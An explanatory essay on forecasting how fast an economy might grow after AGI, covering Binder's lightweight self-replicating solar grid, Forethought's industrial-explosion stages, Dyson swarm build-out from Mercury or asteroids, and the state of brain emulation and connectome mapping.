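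Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, and most of the material in their panels helps them survive decades outdoors. That durability has almost no value in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because by the time a panel is a year old, newer panels outnumber its generation thousands of times over. Binder therefore designed every component to last one year and made it as light as possible. The energy needed to produce a kilogram of material varies by only about a factor of ten across most materials, so thinner layers save far more energy than better materials do.

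The resulting panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over crops. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll it out and fix it to the ground with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each 0.0005 millimetres thick. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make the panel itself.

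Building the equipment that delivers the power takes more energy than building the panels that collect it. A grid that sends electricity 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. Cables, converters and pylons account for more than six of those days, and panels and batteries for about two each. If making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the total would fall to about three days.

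Factories take energy to build too, and fast growth makes this harder to ignore. In a slowly growing economy, the energy spent on an aluminium smelter is spread over decades of output. If the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced little. Binder's equation for the limit on growth is

1/g = p + qg

The left side is the longest payback time that allows a growth rate of g per day. On the right, p is the payback time excluding the factories, and qg is the time that the factories add, which increases with the growth rate. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage, p is 10.4 days and q is 154 days squared. Solving for g gives about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

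Binder compared four designs, with and without storage and long-distance transmission, and added transport delays of up to twelve days between production steps. The shortest possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

The panel's chemistry is fairly close to what laboratories can already do. Similar cells have reached 28% efficiency, and the design needs about 25%. The iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal, are less certain because they depend on a catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours, while the design requires a year. Binder also relied on Anthropic's Claude to size the 36 kinds of plant that would build the grid and to estimate their construction times, which adds uncertainty. Most of the plants would weigh between one-sixth as much and the same as their nearest present-day equivalents. To test how much these estimates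 matter, he assumed instead that the factories would need as much capital as today's industries use, and the doubling time came out at 32 days. An error in the estimates might make doubling take twice as long, but it would not lengthen it from weeks to years.

At that speed, some materials would soon run short. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out before the grid reached 100 terawatts, about five times the power that humanity now uses. With a 16-day doubling time, growing from the present level to 100 terawatts would take less than six weeks. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, but engineers would have to make these changes while the grid was growing.

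### Chips, robots and the rest of the economy

A doubling time of ten days to one month is a bound for energy alone. The whole economy could grow much more slowly, because it can't keep growing faster than the slowest industry it needs. In Binder's model of present industry with robots in place of people, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth.

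He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with a fast-growing grid. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. A chip factory can't run on simplified, one-year equipment unless that equipment can still print features only dozens of atoms wide.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that TSMC, the leading chipmaker, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion. As a rough estimate, TSMC would need about 17 months to duplicate its plant and equipment even if it could spend all its revenue on them. Shulman points out that buyers could pay far more for chips if each one did a skilled worker's job. However, higher prices would not by themselves make lithography machines faster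 to build.

Some readers of Binder's series also expect chips to be the main bottleneck. He replies that chips would be a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, so industry could make up for long waits by building more chip factories early. That works if the waits are a fixed length and the necessary skills can spread quickly. He concedes that the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Nobody has yet analyzed a chip factory as he did the solar grid, so a doubling time of weeks for the whole economy is still a guess.

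### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar figures with much simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on what happens once AI can automate human labour. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first, AI would direct human workers, using cameras and microphones to advise each one and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could roughly double the output of individual workers, triple that of firms, and double the number of people doing manual work as office jobs disappear. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate treats the three gains as independent, although firms are productive partly because they get more out of their workers.

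Robots then take over the physical work and start to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. First, US manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its plant and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but having to build new factories too would raise the doubling time to a year or more. They are not very confident in either method, and elsewhere in the note they put initial doubling times at "a few years".

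This agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first approach, and both studies rely on US data about the value of industrial capital.

Davidson and Hadshar's note differs from Binder's early work mainly in how it treats improvement. Products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them. In most of the industries they examined, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and their own guess for robots is one to five. If robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after those nine months. After 18 doublings, in just under six years, the doubling time would be less than a week.

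Such curves become unreliable when extrapolated far. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate to a billionfold increase in robot production, and their most aggressive case gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is physically absurd. They also warn that one kind of equipment with a worse curve could slow down all the others. Still, the calculation shows why a doubling time measured at the start of a build-out may greatly overstate the doubling time at the end.

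The final stage is nanotechnology. Very small machines have more surface area for their mass, so they can take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect them to copy themselves faster, and use biology to estimate how much faster.

### The argument from fast-breeding organisms

Organisms build copies of themselves, and they prove that physics allows fast replication. Some bacteria double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought consider bacteria too simple to build a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains instead. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. They take days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast machines could double.

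Shulman makes the same argument and adds evidence from technology. The best solar cells already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and another tenfold improvement would be comparable to the progress of the past 70 years. He expects a doubling time for energy of about one month, close to the figure Binder later found using an actual design.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms breed more slowly, and that even a fast-growing human population adds only about 4% a year. An economy that makes computer chips might then take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to a shortage of food. Given unlimited feed, modern farm chickens grow very large in six weeks. People also need years to learn adult skills, while a trained AI can be copied in full.

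These replies explain why robots might multiply faster than animals, but the comparison is also too optimistic in one respect. A laboratory rat eats food that plants, farmers and factories have already made, so the six-week figure leaves out most of the production chain. An automated economy would have to double that chain too, starting from rock and sunlight. Algae start with simple ingredients, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or maintain a large, stable structure.

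In their essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho call the fruit fly comparison "weak evidence" and "prone to reference class tennis", because each side can pick the comparison that suits it. The doubling time is days for fruit flies, six weeks for rats, and about 17 years for humans growing at 4% a year. Biology doesn't determine which of these a robot factory resembles. The analogy shows that physical things can double in days, but a forecast needs a calculation like Binder's, which at least identifies the parts that take time.

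### Whether possible growth is likely growth

Vasco Grilo reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but that one can learn "very little about its likelihood" from it. This is a fair criticism of the calculation itself, because a von Neumann growth rate is the fastest that a set of production methods allows, and no country has ever reinvested all its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

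The tables also have limits, because they record dollars and treat each industry as an average of many products. They contain no industry that makes general-purpose robots, so Binder assembled one from parts of the machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment industries. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print the most advanced chips. The tables can't show whether ASML could double its output in a year. However, the overall result doesn't seem to be peculiar to American data, since Binder found comparable growth rates for most of the other rich countries he examined.

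Binder argues that such fast growth is likely, and not just possible, mainly because of competition. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and countries that chose to grow slowly would soon fall behind. If two equal countries could grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

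He makes a similar argument about regulation. A government could ban the robots, but an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and some country would eventually allow one for the profits. This argument is persuasive over decades but less so for the first few years, because builders would need advanced chips, and the governments that control the supply of chips and chip-making machines could block their sale. A few cooperating governments might delay the start considerably, even if they couldn't prevent it forever.

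Companies often take years to adopt technology that already works, but Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly hired skilled staff than like cars or railways. At worst, he argues, slow adoption would add a few years, a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is true when forecasting a calendar date, but a few years' delay could by itself make a conditional forecast such as "nanotechnology within two years of AGI" wrong.

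Binder's last reply concerns jobs that machines can't do. If people still had to perform one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it, which is plausible for assembling parts but less so for maintaining lithography machines. Twenty-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then, and a build-out that needs dozens of doublings would depend on that.

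## Calculations from physics: the Dyson swarm

Binder's solar grid is an example of exploratory engineering, or design from known physics alone. The method can show that a design breaks no known law and how much energy, material and time it would need once its parts exist, but not whether or when anyone will build it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) similarly find it easy to check a design against current physics, but call predicting when, how and whether anyone could build it "a far more subtle task".

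Rockets illustrate the gap between showing that a technology is possible and predicting when it will arrive. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion and used it to show that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, whereas gunpowder could not. In an essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho rightly count this as a success for the method. But the first rocket reached space 41 years later, and nobody could have calculated that delay from the equation. It depended on how many engineers worked on rockets and how much money they had. In a forecast about AI, those factors are part of the assumption about AI capabilities.

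The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, while discussing how astronomers might search for artificial sources of radiation. He suggested that a civilisation could turn a planet the size of Jupiter into a shell two or three metres thick around its star and live on the captured energy (Smith, 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*). The shell would have to release that energy as heat, at a temperature that depends on its radius and the star's brightness (*Dyson spheres on H-R diagram*, 2026). Dyson soon clarified that he meant a swarm, and called a solid shell "mechanically impossible". *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) finds an exception for certain pairs of stars, if the strength of materials is ignored, but it doesn't apply to the Sun.

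### Taking Mercury apart

Most recent estimates of how long a Dyson swarm would take to build start from a paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about why nobody has seen any aliens. Launching the probes they proposed to every reachable galaxy would use about six hours of the Sun's output, so the plan first needed a way to capture that energy.

Their plan uses the planet Mercury as raw material, in a loop:

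1. Machines lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space.
3. Factories turn the material into collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it runs more mines and launchers.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight striking a collector reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. They also assume that half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that mass would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. On these assumptions, the machines take 31 years and 85 days to dismantle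 Mercury, and they remove most of its mass in the last four years.

The loop runs fast because the collectors are so productive. At Mercury's distance a square metre receives about 9,160 watts, so under these assumptions a collector pays for the launch and processing of another like it in about 32 hours. It can therefore pay for about 270 more each year, but none of them does anything useful until five years after its material leaves the ground. If each collector pays for k new ones a year and each new one starts work after a delay of τ years, the swarm grows at a rate g that satisfies

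g = k × e^(−gτ)

With k = 270 and τ = 5, g is about 1.1 a year, so the doubling time is seven or eight months. This is much shorter than the five-year delay because each collector supplies the energy to make hundreds of others while the first of them is still being processed.

Starting from one square kilometre, this equation reproduces the 31 years. It also gives the effect of changing one assumption at a time:

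| Assumption changed | Years until enough material has left Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Processing takes 1 year instead of 5 | 9 |
| Processing takes 10 years instead of 5 | 56 |
| 1% of the power lifts material instead of 10% | 50 |
| The first array covers 1,000 square kilometres instead of 1 | 25 |
| Collectors weigh a tenth as much | 22 |

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are "not all that important" because exponential growth completes the swarm in a small number of cycles anyway. That is fair for their purpose, since the difference between 9 and 56 years wouldn't matter to aliens with millions of years available. But it matters a great deal when forecasting what happens soon after AGI. The processing time affects the result most, yet it is the input with the least engineering behind it. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years because it seemed comfortably long compared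 with Mercury's 88-day orbit.

The plan also relies on complete automation. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that occurs in nature, including self-replication, and that machines can do any task that people can, including building more factories. It predicts such abilities "over the next few millennia", so the 31 years begin only once they exist. In an interview with Sandberg about the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted a summary that made the result conditional on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". AGI with capable robots might satisfy that condition, but the paper doesn't calculate how long AGI would need to design the mines, launchers and orbital factories.

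The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to build the launchers. The 32-hour payback time covers only the collector's own material. For Binder's grid on Earth, counting more than the panels raised the payback time from 28 hours to ten days. The launchers on Mercury would have to be enormous, because removing nearly all of the planet in four years would mean lifting about 35 kilograms every second from each square metre of its surface.

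### Fifty-eight doublings

A simpler calculation leaves out the mining and counts only the number of times the power supply must double. A large power station produces about a gigawatt, and the Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The ratio is 3.8 × 10¹⁷, or about 58 doublings. The build-out would take 58 years at one doubling a year, or about 2.2 years at one a fortnight.

The table gives the years needed to capture all of the Sun's output from three different starting points.

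| Power at the start | Doubling every year | Every six months | Every month | Every fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 68 | 34 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 gigawatt | 58 | 29 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 terawatt | 48 | 24 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Making the first shipment a million times larger shortens the build-out by less than a third, while cutting the doubling time from a year to two weeks shortens it by 96%. A government would therefore gain much more if its engineers halved the doubling time than if it spent a fortune on a larger first shipment.

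Likewise, a swarm that captures a thousandth of the Sun's light is only ten doublings from capturing all of it, yet it already supplies about 20 billion times as much power as humanity now uses.

The doubling times used here, from a year down to a fortnight, come from Binder's and Forethought's estimates for industry on Earth.

### Why factories may multiply more slowly in space

Building in space is at a very early stage. In November 2026, *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* (Howell, 2026) reported that a robot had built part of an antenna in orbit, the first autonomous construction there by a robot. According to *A robot just built a structure in space for the first time* (McRae, 2026), Caltech built the robot for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and it joined composite tubes into sections of truss. This is a useful first step, but assembling a kit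 of parts is much less than mining the material and making the parts.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calls the next stage, in which machines off the Earth make and test a limited range of products, a credible engineering campaign for "the next few decades". It gives the growth rate after that as the rate at which industrial plant can make new plant, multiplied by the share of output reinvested, minus the rate at which old plant wears out. If plant could reproduce itself in a year, with half of the output reinvested and 10% of the plant wearing out each year, the stock would grow at 0.4 a year and double in about 21 months.

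Imported parts can help start such a network, but a Dyson swarm needs too much material to depend on them. With the collector weight that Armstrong and Sandberg use, the collectors have a total mass of about 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms. If one millionth of that had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, rockets would have to carry up 165 trillion tonnes. The factories would therefore need to make everything themselves, including chips, which are also the most uncertain part of Binder's analysis. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) outlines a lunar industry that recycles all its chemicals and could copy itself completely if it also had material from asteroids. Simple machines have an advantage over sophisticated ones when every part must be made locally, so the best equipment on Earth may not multiply fastest on the Moon.

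#### Heat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines a more basic problem, which is getting rid of heat. Machines on Mercury would turn much of the power they received into heat, and in a vacuum that heat can escape only as radiation. If Mercury received the Sun's whole output and turned it into heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

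The heat that Mercury can radiate at a tolerable temperature therefore limits how fast anyone can take it apart. If half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat, which is more efficient than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the job would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin (roughly where Mercury's rocks melt) and 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. The limit would start to matter about two decades into the 31-year schedule, just before most of the planet is supposed to leave.

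An online critic had earlier argued that the plan broke the second law of thermodynamics, because mirrors can't focus sunlight to be brighter than the Sun's surface. Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert the light to electricity or microwaves, so the limit on mirrors didn't apply. He was right about that, but his reply doesn't explain how machinery could survive on a molten planet.

A better way around the heat limit is to use much less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expected most of a collector to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. Iron film that thin weighs about eight grams per square metre, so a full swarm would need about 0.1% of the planet. Lifting that much takes about one six-hundredth of the energy needed to lift all of Mercury. At 1,000 kelvin, the heat limit would then allow the job to be finished in about 23 years instead of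 14,000, though the struts would add to that.

Still lighter collectors, made of foil, could hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Dyson sphere*, a complete shell of this foil at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have about the same mass as the asteroid Pallas. The foil would have to weigh 0.78 grams per square metre, and the lightest carbon-fibre sail material so far weighs about four times as much. Sandberg has since come to prefer this kind of swarm, for which the biggest asteroids would provide enough material.

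#### Materials and orbits

Small asteroids also shed heat more easily. The energy needed to pull a body apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, while the surface area that radiates heat rises only with the square. An asteroid with a hundredth of Mercury's radius would therefore need about a million times less lifting energy per square metre of surface. But the whole asteroid belt has a mass of only about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and a swarm at Mercury's distance with collectors as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's would need about 70 times that. The asteroid plan therefore depends on thin collectors.

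Ordinary solar cells would not be thin enough. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes a partial swarm of silicon cells at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Peters chose that distance to keep both the cells and the Earth cool. Thompson's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that this partial swarm would warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees Celsius, but a complete sphere would warm it by 140. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would instead block the sunlight that life on Earth depends on, unless its builders left a gap. Either effect might well lead people on Earth to object before the swarm's last few doublings in size.

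Collisions would also become more likely towards the end. Once the collectors cover most of the sky around the Sun, an unguided one on a random orbit would probably hit another within a few orbits. *Ground to Dust* (2025) studies how the debris from such collisions could destroy the rest of a swarm. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests using the pressure of sunlight to hold the orbits in parallel planes, like a stack of rings, so that they never cross. Reflectors of the right weight and size could keep such orbits without active control, which makes guidance easier but restricts the design.

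#### Travel time

No amount of intelligence can entirely remove the delays caused by distance. Smith compares NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which took seven months to reach Mars, with the European and Japanese BepiColombo probe, which set out for Mercury in 2018 on a journey planned to last seven years. Mercury takes longer to reach mainly because it moves so fast around the Sun. A spacecraft must change its speed by 12.58 kilometres per second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.83 at Mars. More powerful rockets could shorten the trip, but the first machines would still take months or years to arrive.

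A delay that recurs in every cycle limits the swarm's doubling time, while a one-time delay adds only its own length to the build-out. Coasting from the asteroid belt to Mercury's distance takes about a year. If every new collector made that trip before it powered anything, and then supplied the energy for another collector every 32 hours (Armstrong and Sandberg's figure), the swarm would double about every two months. For the swarm to double every two weeks, each working collector would have to supply the energy for more than a billion new ones a year.

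Doubling every two weeks in space is therefore plausible only if mines, factories and collectors form a complete loop in one place, or in many separate places, and the products travel to their final orbits afterwards. This is easier near Mercury than in the asteroid belt, because sunlight is far stronger there, although heat is harder to shed. Even at Mars, a collector needs 23 times the area to gather the same power as at Mercury.

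### The dispute over dates

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has suggested some of the shortest times. Around the end of 2022, he wrote that if he had finished an earlier AI scenario, it would have reached Dyson swarms in about 2028 or 2029. He thought construction with mature technology might take a couple of years, or less than one, depending on how fast replicating nanomachines could double. He pointed out that grass doubles in about a month and that car factories produce roughly their own weight in cars each year.

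One reader replied that building a swarm within eight years would need technology that practically broke the laws of physics, and gave it a one-in-a-million chance. When Kokotajlo questioned this further, the reader gave an 80% chance that known physics rules out fast enough replicators, which is a much weaker claim. Whether such machines can exist is a separate dispute.

Kokotajlo's estimate would require equipment to grow from a million tonnes to the mass of Mercury, which takes about 47 doublings. To finish in two years, the equipment must double every 16 days, which happens to match Binder's figure for a solar grid on Earth. Finishing in one year would require doubling every eight days. Neither rate is absurd by itself, since some living things double faster. The heat limit is a stronger objection, because at these speeds most of Mercury's mass would have to leave the planet within weeks.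 The critics are therefore right about Mercury, but they haven't shown that it's impossible to build a swarm of very light collectors from many small asteroids in a few years.

Estimates at the slower end have weak support too. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about who might come to control the solar system, proposes a swarm made from asteroids and says a full one would take "definitely longer than 20 years but not as long as 60". Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, asked where both numbers came from. The post's author conceded that, to readers, the range "comes out of nowhere", and asked them to treat it as a subjective opinion. It came mostly from an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model that used asteroids and different orbits and accounted for refining.

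Kokotajlo replied that with a one-month doubling time, a million-tonne colony could take Mercury apart in about four years. He noted that this ignored heat, and that cold asteroids might avoid the problem. The author then agreed that turning asteroid material into collectors might take days or weeks instead of five years, and suggested that a shortage of some rare material, needed for onboard computers or ion thrusters, was more likely to limit the speed of construction. That concession greatly weakened the claim that construction would "definitely" take more than 20 years. Both also treated Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year delay as roughly the doubling time. At that rate, the 55 doublings from one square kilometre to a complete swarm would take about 275 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own total is 36 years, including the time to process the last of the material.

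Another commenter on the post objected to the starting point, arguing that most of the necessary technologies don't exist and that the groups working on them are separate and short of money. The commenter likened the gap between today's research on using space resources and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. This objection is about development time, so the build-out could still be fast once the technologies exist. Abundant AI could also remove much of the delay by making up for a shortage of researchers, but it would do less to shorten the years of testing equipment in orbit.

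Smith's plan shows how much a swarm's projected power and timeline depend on automation. He proposes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched into Mars orbit. Construction could begin by 2040, and within fifty years the swarm would supply about 18 terawatts, as much power as humanity used in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply about seven trillion times as much after 36 years. Smith expects human workers to arrive on the second round of flights, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg assume self-replicating machines that use all their power for further growth.

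Forecasters in general don't expect anything close to Kokotajlo's dates. On the prediction site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* In late 2025, the 46 people who had answered put the chance at 0.3%. Slow doubling can't explain such a low figure, because a swarm counts as under construction long before it is large. The forecasters must have doubted that anyone would be able to start within five years of AGI, or would want to.

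## Project plans broken into steps: brain uploading

Forecasting brain uploading, unlike forecasting a Dyson swarm, mainly means estimating development time. Researchers have broken the work into fairly detailed steps, so a forecaster can estimate each one separately.

Brain uploading involves two main tasks. One is to scan a particular brain and record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. This gives the brain's starting state. The other is to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. These rules determine what the brain does next.

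Scanning destroys the brain and is done after death. A laboratory preserves the tissue with chemicals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and images every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and every synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another).

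The rules of slow processes are harder to learn than those of fast ones. Decades of experiments have established how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. Neuroscientists know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over hours, and less still about how connections form and disappear over weeks. Most existing models leave out these slow changes, which limits them to short stretches of activity.

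*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. By the report's standard, even a minimal emulation needs an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical signals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once.

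### Sandberg's model of 2014

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the plan to take Mercury apart, made an early attempt to turn these requirements into dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that an emulation could exist once four conditions held:

1. Computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain in the necessary detail.
2. Some project has the money to buy that much computing.
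3. A scanner can record a whole human brain at that level of detail.
4. Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a working model.

A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. In Sandberg's model, these quantities included the emulation's level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the future path of computing prices. Serious work on scanning began at some point in the next 30 years and typically took about another decade, while the time needed for neuroscience varied far more. The emulation arrived when the slowest part was ready, so a run with the computers ready in 2050, the scanner in 2041 and the neuroscience in 2066 gave a date of 2066.

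In 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg's results depend heavily on the inputs. When he used a different record of past computer prices, the share of runs that never produced an emulation rose from 20% to 51%, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common bottleneck. He warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses.

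Hardware now looks like less of an obstacle. Damon Binder, who designed the self-copying solar grid, estimates that a human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly for their memory. Renting 20,000 of them at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget range. But Sandberg thought emulation would probably be unfeasible if it had to track individual proteins.

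The model has no term for research done by AI. In a forecast that assumes AGI, such research would mainly affect how long the neuroscience takes, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate.

### The plan with human researchers

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The field has made much more progress on mapping how neurons are wired than on recording their activity. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each cell fire. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about a million of a mouse's 70 million.

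The failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans* is a common argument against short timelines. Researchers published the connectome of its 302 neurons in 1986, but no one has yet built a faithful emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons attributes this to a shortage of recordings, because a crawling worm twists too much for current software to track each neuron. That is a reasonable defence of emulation in principle, but it also means that a connectome alone has not been enough to emulate even a worm.

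Recording every neuron in a mammal may never be practical, because light scatters before it reaches the deeper parts of the brain. Researchers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole brain.

Mapping the wiring is more predictable, because dead tissue can be imaged slowly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the tracing. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work for one person.

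AI is already reducing this cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Another is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio has also found a way to label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes neurons easier to tell apart.

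Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates a mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human model could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which extends the range to the late 2090s. The estimate of tens of billions depends on prices falling further, because scaling up from a mouse puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

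He doubts that AI would shorten this schedule as much as its speed suggests. AI could greatly accelerate some steps, but he is sceptical that the gains would multiply across a project with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Much of the work can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow, and people learn many of the skills only through years in a laboratory. The equipment is expensive, and using human brain tissue raises ethical questions. Neuroscientists might also discover that a good model needs hundreds of kinds of molecular information instead of a few.

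### The newest maps and models

The largest connectome by number of neurons maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Google and the Janelia research campus worked on it for a decade. The human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, so mapping it would require much faster methods.

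A map of the brain alone also leaves out much of what controls behaviour. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, a map of the fly's entire nervous system indicates that local circuits throughout the body help control its behaviour. Someone uploading a brain would therefore also have to model or replace some circuits outside it.

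Researchers have begun to connect wiring with activity and learning in fish. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and activity from the same larval zebrafish. Another team used a partial connectome of an elephantnose fish, together with other data, to model how one of its circuits learns to predict sensory signals. The second study is more relevant to the rules of learning than a larger map would be, but it covers only one specialised circuit.

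The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A five-year project led by the Allen Institute aims to map up to ten cubic millimetres, 2 to 3% of the brain, using two fast electron microscopes. Mapping a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

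The most widely noticed result of 2026 was a virtual fly from the startup Eon Systems. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that the team joined an existing brain model to an existing body model. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the simulated senses and sends commands to the body. But the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The visual system hardly affects behaviour, and learning and hormones are largely missing. The fly falls well short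 of the minimum standard for an emulation in the 2025 report, which Eon team member Philip Shiu co-wrote.

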